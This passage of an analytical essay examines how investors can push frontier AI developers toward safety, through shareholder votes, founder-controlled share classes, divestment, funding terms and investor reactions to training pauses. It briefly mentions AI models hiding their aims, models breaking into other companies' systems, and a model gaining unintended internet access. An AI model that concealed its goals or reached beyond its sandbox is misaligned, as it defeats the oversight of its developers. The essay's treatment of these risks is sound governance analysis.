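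Glass Lewis explains the low support for the Alphabet oversight proposal in a similar way. It thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proponent has found a clear problem and offered a sensible solution. It also suggests that investors may worry that audit committees already have too much to do. This is a fair reason to reject a badly designed committee, because an expert in company accounts may know little about misaligned models, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

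The largest index managers rarely support proposals of this kind. In the 2024 season Vanguard backed none of about 400 environmental and social proposals in the United States, and BlackRock backed about 4% worldwide. Both said that many proposals were too prescriptive, lacked economic merit or asked for things companies already did. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Legal & General, also large investors, supported the 2024 AI proposal at Apple.

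Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. This may not mean that investors became less worried about AI, because the proposals covered different subjects each year, ISS supported fewer of them, and companies published more about their AI policies. Patterson and colleagues found that many institutions now judge each proposal separately and support requests that are financially material and specific to the company. A proposal on loss of control could meet that standard at a developer whose models had already broken into other companies' systems.

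### Private talks and coalitions

Large investors do much of their work with companies in private. They write to the board or meet executives, and may threaten to file a proposal if the talks fail. Proponents withdrew about a quarter of environmental and social proposals in 2026, often after the company agreed to do something. Outsiders seldom learn what the investor asked for, so they can't easily tell whether the investor changed anything.

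Coalitions give small investors more influence. In 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social goals, began organising investors to press technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. The share of the 200 companies it followed with such principles rose from about a fifth in 2023 to about a quarter a year later. But ChatGPT also made AI a public concern in those years, and governments drafted AI laws, so we can't credit the rise to investors without comparing companies the coalition approached with similar ones it didn't. Publishing principles is also easy and need not change how a company tests its models.

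The best-documented campaign concerns military use of AI. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by the faith-based group Investor Advocates for Social Justice, describes a shareholder proposal that asks Microsoft whether its checks prevent customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The proposal cites the company's discovery that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. An order of Catholic sisters is the lead filer, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they own more than $300 million of shares, nearly four times as much as the previous year's filers, but still only about 0.01% of Microsoft. The 26% support for the previous year's proposal must therefore have come mostly from investors who had not filed it. Shareholders will vote again on 8 December 2026.

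Microsoft responded to the misuse in September 2025 by cutting off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and in June 2026 it published a summary of its investigation. Investor Advocates for Social Justice calls the summary inadequate because it doesn't explain the method or the detailed findings. The group also says Microsoft's first review missed the misuse, and that the company carried out the second only after journalists reported the misuse. Employees had been protesting since 2024. Investors probably added to the pressure, but journalists and employees seem to deserve more of the credit.

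Alphabet's new board committee on risk and compliance is another doubtful success. The company created it in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the AI oversight proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal may have influenced the company. But Alphabet had already promised to create such a committee, and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, when it settled a lawsuit by pension funds over its antitrust problems. The settlement shows that shareholders can win larger changes in court than they usually win through votes, although the lawsuit did not concern AI safety.

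Very large fund managers have a legal reason to avoid pressuring companies in private talks. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if it doesn't try to influence control of the company. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor may lose this option if it pressures a company, for example by threatening to vote against directors unless they adopt a policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the change. They can still ask what a developer does to prevent loss of control of its AI, but it is now riskier for them to threaten a vote against directors if the answer is unsatisfactory.

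### Who can outvote the other shareholders

At several frontier developers, investors could vote together for a safety measure and still be outvoted. At Anthropic, for example, public investors bought Class A shares with one vote each, while a company owned by the seven founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Class F share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic can't dilute its voting power by issuing more shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a warning in the prospectus that public shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote.

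The founders' extra votes also apply to shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A proposal for stricter testing would fail with 49.9% of the vote if the founders opposed it, even if every Class A holder supported it. An investor would do better to persuade four of the seven founders. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public shareholders decide the result. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

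The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, so the founders do not choose most of the board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have legal protection if investors sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no provision in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders overrule the trust, but noted that the trust agreement is not public.

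| Company | Who can outvote other shareholders | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders | 50.1% of most votes, while the trust elects four of seven directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 53% of votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 84% of votes around the time of the listing |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Appoints and removes the directors of the business |
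| Microsoft and Amazon | Nobody | One vote per share |

Shareholders have repeatedly tried to end these arrangements. At Alphabet in 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1% of votes. If all the ten-vote shares opposed it, the most it could have received was about 32%, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that 96% of other votes were in favour. This is the highest possible figure, because people other than directors and executives own almost 8% of the ten-vote shares and may have supported the proposal. If they all did, support among the other shareholders was closer to 80%. Either way, a large majority of outside shareholders wanted change. The same proposal had received 31% in 2023, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and the company kept its structure.

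SpaceX limits shareholders further. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* puts Musk's stake at 42.5% of the equity, about half his share of the votes, and reports that only Musk can remove himself. Shareholders must take disputes to arbitration instead of court, so they could not easily repeat the lawsuit that won a new committee at Alphabet. SpaceX also adopted stricter rules on proposals under a Texas law that lets companies accept them only from investors who own $1 million or 3% of the shares and who ask holders of at least 67% of the shares for support. Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that the structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

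The pension officials who wrote to SpaceX in May called its arrangements "novel and extreme", as quoted in Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). Yet investors have had little financial reason to avoid such companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal rights trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the gains, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control.

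### Whether insulation makes a developer safer

Suppose Anthropic delays a powerful model because tests suggest that the model hides its aims, and the delay lowers revenue and the share price. If every share had an equal vote, a hedge fund could buy a few percent of the company, argue that the directors were wasting shareholders' money, and campaign to replace them. Because the shares do not have equal votes, the founders and the trust can ignore such a campaign.

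This danger is realistic, because hedge funds already press companies to move faster on AI. Westcott reports that Irenic Capital urged Snap to speed up its use of AI to cut costs. Snap later announced it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and adopt more AI. Starboard Value made a similar demand at TripAdvisor and won four of ten board seats in a settlement. No proposal for more caution about AI has won anything comparable. However, neither Snap nor TripAdvisor trains frontier models, and Snap may have planned the cuts anyway.

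The same insulation would also prevent an index fund that wanted more caution from using its votes to check founders who were too optimistic about a risky release. Founders may also want growth for financial reasons. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but each founder's remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion.

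For now, outside shareholders seem more likely to press for speed than for caution. Even without the ten-vote shares, none of the 2026 AI proposals at Alphabet would have passed. But at Palantir, 56% of non-insider votes supported a human rights assessment, so outsiders can sometimes favour restraint when insiders don't. If index funds began to treat AI catastrophes as a risk to their whole portfolios, founder control would become a more serious obstacle.

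Founders with voting control can keep whatever policy they prefer, and investors can't easily correct a founder who becomes careless. Founders can outvote everyone else at both Anthropic and SpaceX, yet Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and SpaceX's xAI received a failing grade. Anthropic's trust makes the company less dependent on its founders' judgment than SpaceX is on Musk's.

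Investors who care mainly about returns may see this protection as a drawback. In June Rolfes gave Anthropic 8 out of 10 for governance but thought the score could fall as low as 5.5, depending partly on what the prospectus disclosed about founder control and the trust. A 5.5 would have lowered the company's total score only from 8.2 to 7.7. Axios also suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

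### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 tested whether a board could resist investors who had no power to elect it. A non-profit board controlled the business, and OpenAI had told investors to think of their money as something like a donation. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

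Investors had no vote, so several pressed the board to bring Altman back, and some considered suing. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

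The conflict between profit and safety explains only part of Altman's reinstatement. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the previous board had dismissed him because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Employees may also have supported him because the board barely explained its decision. If the board had published evidence of a dangerous model, it might have kept the support of more employees.

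The crisis still shows that legal control can give little power when a company depends on people who are free to leave. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman and could have refused to take him back, but the company would then have had few employees. Microsoft had no vote, but it had influence because it could offer those employees jobs, computing and money. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept its power over the board and held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. A future board could still face the threat of employees leaving en masse.

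Anthropic is less exposed to investors in one respect, because it has already collected their money. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But that is only about a seventh of the $819 billion that Morningstar estimates it has committed to spend on computing. Most of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but Anthropic needs their computing. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance it and bought about $1 billion of shares. Suppliers could therefore put pressure on Anthropic in a crisis even without votes.

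Anthropic's rules also give employees a limited formal role. The trust appoints four directors, and TechCrunch reported in October that for one specific seat, the board's nominating committee can object to the trust's appointment of a director or dismissal of one without cause. If the committee objects, employees decide by a vote. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL. If staff sided with the founders as strongly as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, they could block the trust's choice for that seat.

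The trust's fourth board seat could decide a dispute about safety. It was empty in October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He would therefore have made the decision if the board had split equally over whether to delay a dangerous model.

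## Selling shares, refusing to fund and the cost of capital

An investor who can't outvote a developer's founders can still sell the developer's shares or refuse to fund it. Selling existing shares takes nothing directly from the company, since the buyer pays the seller. But if enough investors refuse to own the shares, the price falls and stays low, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 120 million new shares at $83 each, or about 133 million at $75.

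A higher cost of capital stops projects that were barely worth doing. A developer that expects a $10 billion data centre to return $11 billion a year later will build it if capital costs 9% a year, but not if it costs 11%. If it expects a training run to return $15 billion on the same outlay, it will go ahead at either rate.

### How far selling moves the cost of capital

The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate that socially conscious investors barely change the cost of capital at present. In slides on the same research, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give an approximate formula. With simpler letters, it is

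rise in required return = P × w × f/(1 − f) × (1 − ρ²)

P is the yearly risk premium on shares. The shunned companies make up a fraction w of the market, and the investors who refuse to own them hold a fraction f of all invested money. The remaining investors must own more of the shunned shares than they otherwise would, and f/(1 − f) measures how much more. ρ is the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest of the market. If the two always moved together, ρ would be 1 and the remaining investors would swap one for the other without wanting any extra return.

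Berk and van Binsbergen set P at 6%, w at 27%, f at 2% and ρ at 0.93:

6% × 0.27 × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) = 0.0044%

For a company with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%, raising the discount rate by 0.0044 percentage points lowers the company's value by about 0.1%. If refusers held 33% of the market, the highest estimate from the sustainable investment industry, the rate would rise by about 0.11 points. They conclude that refusers would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible American shares. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

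Investors can affect a specialised AI developer somewhat more easily by shunning its shares, because they are more volatile than the market and less correlated with it. The full formula multiplies the result by the square of the ratio of the shunned shares' volatility to the market's. The table assumes that a developer makes up 2% of the market, has a correlation of 0.5 with it and is three times as volatile. The last column uses a 12% discount rate and 6% growth.

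| Share of invested money that refuses to own the developer | Rise in required return | Fall in the developer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 points | 0.3% |
| 33% | 0.4 points | 6% |
| 50% | 0.8 points | 12% |
| 80% | 3.2 points | 35% |

These inputs are invented, and the approximation is less reliable when many investors refuse. Even so, a third of all invested money would have to boycott the developer to lower its value by 6%, which is less than its shares can move in a day. Index funds could not easily join the boycott. Selling may also leave the company with less cautious owners, because people who sell over safety concerns probably care more about safety than the people who buy their shares.

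### Refusing to provide new money

Refusing to buy newly issued shares directly denies a company money. Most large companies pay for their investments from profits and can go years without selling shares, but frontier developers need a great deal of outside money. Anthropic closed a $65 billion private round about a week before it filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The listing then raised $81.3 billion.

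Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because plenty of other investors will step in. This argument is convincing for a small project but less so when a developer wants tens of billions of dollars at once, since few investors can provide several billion each.

OpenAI had trouble recruiting such investors in late 2026. Some cut their allocations as a deadline approached, and by early November the company had secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that investors complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was using up cash too quickly. In September it had also told them that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly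 $20 billion less than the figure it gave a month earlier. Anthropic's listing had added to the pressure, and AI shares had fallen.

None of these reasons is about safety. The closest is the fear of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the midterm elections, which Landymore cites as one cause of the fall in AI shares. OpenAI's trouble shows that investors can refuse to back a frontier developer on a scale that matters, but they did so to protect their money.

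OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in a single quarter, so the full $20 billion would cover less than five months of losses at that rate. A longer funding shortage could force the company to train fewer large models, but competitors might take its place. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic are more focused on beating each other than on safety. If he is right, refusing to fund one but not the other would mostly change which company is ahead.

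### When scarce money makes a company worse

Expensive capital may also make a developer more reckless. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that heavy polluters emitted more greenhouse gases when capital became more expensive. Companies that already had low emissions hardly changed them when capital became cheaper.

In an earlier draft, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) explain this with the example of a polluter choosing between its existing dirty process and a cleaner one. The cleaner process requires new equipment now and earns its profits later. A higher cost of capital makes later profits worth less, so the dirty process becomes more attractive. To check that financing was the cause, they studied several kinds of change in the cost of capital that probably had little to do with a company's own environmental decisions. In one test, they compared the responses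 of heavily indebted companies and other companies to good news for their whole industry, because such news lowers the cost of capital most for companies close to financial distress.

A frontier developer could face a similar choice. It could release a model now and earn $20 billion in a year, or test it for another year and earn $23 billion in two years because customers would trust it more. With a 12% cost of capital, the tested model is worth $18.3 billion today and the rushed one $17.9 billion. If the cost of capital rises to 18%, the tested model is worth $16.5 billion and the rushed one $16.9 billion, so the developer would be better off financially skipping the extra year of testing.

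The comparison with pollution has limits. Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions relative to a company's output, so a polluter does not count as cleaner just because it shrinks. An investor worried about frontier AI, however, may want developers to shrink, since a developer with less money can buy less computing and train less powerful models. Whether scarce capital makes AI safer therefore depends on whether the danger comes more from large training runs or from hurried releases. The case for withholding money is stronger for an investor who thinks today's models are fairly harmless but their successors will not be.

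Hartzmark and Shue claim only that supporters of sustainable investing have overlooked this effect, not that such investing does harm overall. They also found that investors reward the wrong improvements. The insurer Travelers emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted 5.1 million. Martin Marietta would save more carbon by cutting its emissions by 1% than Travelers would by eliminating its own. A fund that sold frontier developers and bought insurers with good AI policies would make the same mistake, because an insurer can do very little to prevent a model from escaping control.

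### Leaving or staying to vote

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them, in a model where a company can pay a cost to prevent a larger harm to everyone else. Some investors in the model are socially responsible, meaning they give other people's welfare a fraction of the weight they give their own.

Voting works well in this model even if that fraction is tiny. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of expected harm. If shareholders approve it, someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $10,000, while society gains $40 billion on balance. An investor who weights that gain at one millionth values it at $40,000, so they vote in favour. The measure passes as long as most investors care this much.

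Selling requires far more generosity from investors than voting does. It lowers the share price, and selfish investors then buy some of the shares, which cancels part of the effect. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody will divest unless the most responsible investors would themselves be willing to pay most of the cost of preventing the harm. If most investors are completely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling does somewhat better. Selling can also do damage by pressuring a company into a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents.

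The model assumes that votes are binding and that everyone knows how large the harm is, but neither is true of frontier developers. Founders can outvote the public at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and investors disagree about the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of thousands. Selling or refusing to buy may be the only direct pressure an outside shareholder can apply at these companies, though it is weak. At Microsoft and Amazon, where each share has one vote, an investor who cares about AI safety has a good reason to keep the shares.

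### Terms in private rounds

Broccardo and colleagues cite a review which found that selling has little lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but can affect valuations in other kinds of investment. Private funding is probably one of these, because a few investors negotiate directly with the company. They routinely ask for board seats, regular information and vetoes over certain decisions, and they can pay in stages. For example, the lead investor in a $20 billion round could hold back $5 billion until an outside evaluator confirmed that the developer's models were hard to steal.

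Funders have sometimes used their money to gain influence over AI companies for the sake of safety. In 2017 the foundation then called Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. The foundation was financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic's first large round, in 2021, raised $124 million. Its $65 billion round in 2026 was more than 500 times as large, so such individuals could no longer supply much of the money.

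Other well-known conditions came from the developer or from the government. OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. Later investors pushed for a more conventional corporate structure. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese group SoftBank in 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not adopted one by the end of the year. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments, including that a committee of the non-profit could stop the release of a model. Funding contracts are usually confidential, so investors may have negotiated safety terms that are not public.

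Developers with many willing investors can refuse such terms. OpenAI was short of money in late 2026, which should have strengthened the bargaining position of anyone who could supply the rest of its funding round. But an investor who made safety demands would have had to compete with others who might not. HedgeCo.Net reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm.

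A developer's need for money can also change its principles. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that it was hard to stay at the frontier without that capital. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom". A critic discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

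### The campaign before Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors did not. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter.

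Tegmark also addressed prospective investors. According to DMNews, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but boasted to investors that self-improving AI was their "competitive advantage". His message could attract buyers as easily as deter them, because an investor who cares only about profit may welcome such an advantage.

Some people who wanted to delay the listing had opposite aims for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop advanced AI development. David Sacks, who called in September for a pause in the listing, wants the United States to develop AI faster and has long accused Anthropic of using fear for political advantage. Sacks, too, described Anthropic as racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone. If they had succeeded, the delay would not have shown that investors demanded more safety.

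The offering went ahead in full, but that is weak evidence about how persuasive the statement was, because banks gather most orders for new shares in the days before they set the price, and the statement came out at the very end of that period. The first trades were at $111.50, which suggests that many people wanted shares at the offer price of $83 and could not get them. If a boycott had lowered the opening price by 10%, to about $100, Anthropic would still have received $83 for each share. A campaign against a popular listing must therefore drive away all the surplus buyers before it reduces the amount the company raises, although a lower share price afterwards would mean the company raises less per share in its next sale.

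At the opening bell, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Investors learned of a delay eleven days later.

### Whether markets punish restraint

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused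 the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. A reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could set it back more than the delay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news besides the delay may have moved the price. Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, and *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes much of the rise to rumours of a breakthrough. The shares were also recovering from a sell-off that followed a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. They had risen the previous Friday, and the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% on Monday (EconoTimes'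 *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)).

Even without the rumours, the cost of the delay would have been hard to detect. With a 12% discount rate, postponing all of a company's future cash flows by six weeks lowers its value by 1.3%. Anthropic's loss should be smaller because its existing models kept earning money, unless competitors took its customers during the delay. If its shares move by about 5% on an ordinary day, researchers would need around 60 similar announcements to detect an average fall of 1.3% with reasonable confidence.

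The analysts' reaction is more informative than the share price. MarketWatch reported that Ygal Arounian of Wedbush expected no "material impacts" on revenue and said investors already allowed for short delays, though he thought longer delays could change this. An investor can agree with him and still object to a six-month pause, which would lower the value by about 5.5% on the same assumptions and leave Anthropic paying for computing it had planned to use for training.

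The nonprofit METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. As progress accelerates, investors may become less patient with delays of the same length.

OpenAI paused too, but it had no public share price to show how investors reacted. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its funding round ran into trouble in the following weeks. The investors quoted about that round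 blamed OpenAI's finances, and the revised revenue figure from September is enough to explain the trouble without the pauses.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April is the clearest case of a developer showing restraint and still raising money. The company gave the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and closed the $65 billion round the next month. But the restriction also publicised how capable the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Investors may have been paying for that ability and hoping that Anthropic would soon sell it more widely. It did so in June, with a model of the same class that had stronger safeguards.

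| Case in 2026 | Restraint | What happened to funding | Main difficulty in reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Limited release of Mythos | $65 billion round closed in May | The restriction advertised the model |
| OpenAI, August | Two-week pause in some training | Sought $30 billion in September | No public share price |
| OpenAI, September | Pause in training and testing top models | Target cut to $20 billion | Revenue revision the same month |
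| Anthropic, November | Training delayed to January | Shares rose 15.9% in a day | Encryption rumours |

Developers chose when and how long to pause, and they may have avoided pauses that would have upset investors. These cases show that a strong company can pause briefly and still raise money, but they offer little evidence about a weak company or one that gives up its lead. It would be a more useful test if a regulator unexpectedly made one listed developer wait several months while its competitors continued.

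### Making money cheaper for safer developers

Investors could reward safety with cheaper capital only if they could measure safety and developers could not raise money as cheaply elsewhere. Lenders already offer a suitable contract, the sustainability-linked loan, whose interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets a target such as lower emissions. The rate usually changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On a $50 billion loan, a discount of 0.05 points saves the borrower $25 million a year. That would pay for outside security checks but not for a six-week delay that cost shareholders 1.3% of $1.5 trillion, or almost $20 billion.

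The target also has to be hard to fake. As with ESG ratings, rewarding developers for reporting few incidents would encourage them to hide some. Lenders could instead require independent testing. Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", and lenders could base the interest rate on the evaluators' reports.

Insurance could have a larger effect if the law required it before a developer released a powerful model. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, all of them help pay the rest. A similar rule would give frontier developers a financial interest in one another's safety. An insurer could also refuse to cover a model until the developer fixed a problem, which would stop the release instead of making it slightly more expensive. But Congress limited the nuclear industry's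 total liability, and a similar limit for AI would leave the worst disasters mostly uninsured.

Stronger liability would make investors care about those disasters before they happened. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have become a catastrophe. If an incident did $7 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be about $1 billion. Shareholders would pay for the risk while the company could still afford it. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and developers would dispute their estimates.

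A stock exchange could require a frontier developer to publish independent safety tests before listing, or regulators could make all exchanges do so. Such a rule would put real pressure on a company that needed to raise as much money from public investors as Anthropic did. An exchange acting alone would risk losing the listing to another exchange, and a developer with rich private backers could avoid the rule by staying private. The rule also would not stop Alphabet or Meta from spending their own profits on AI, unless it applied to companies that are already listed.
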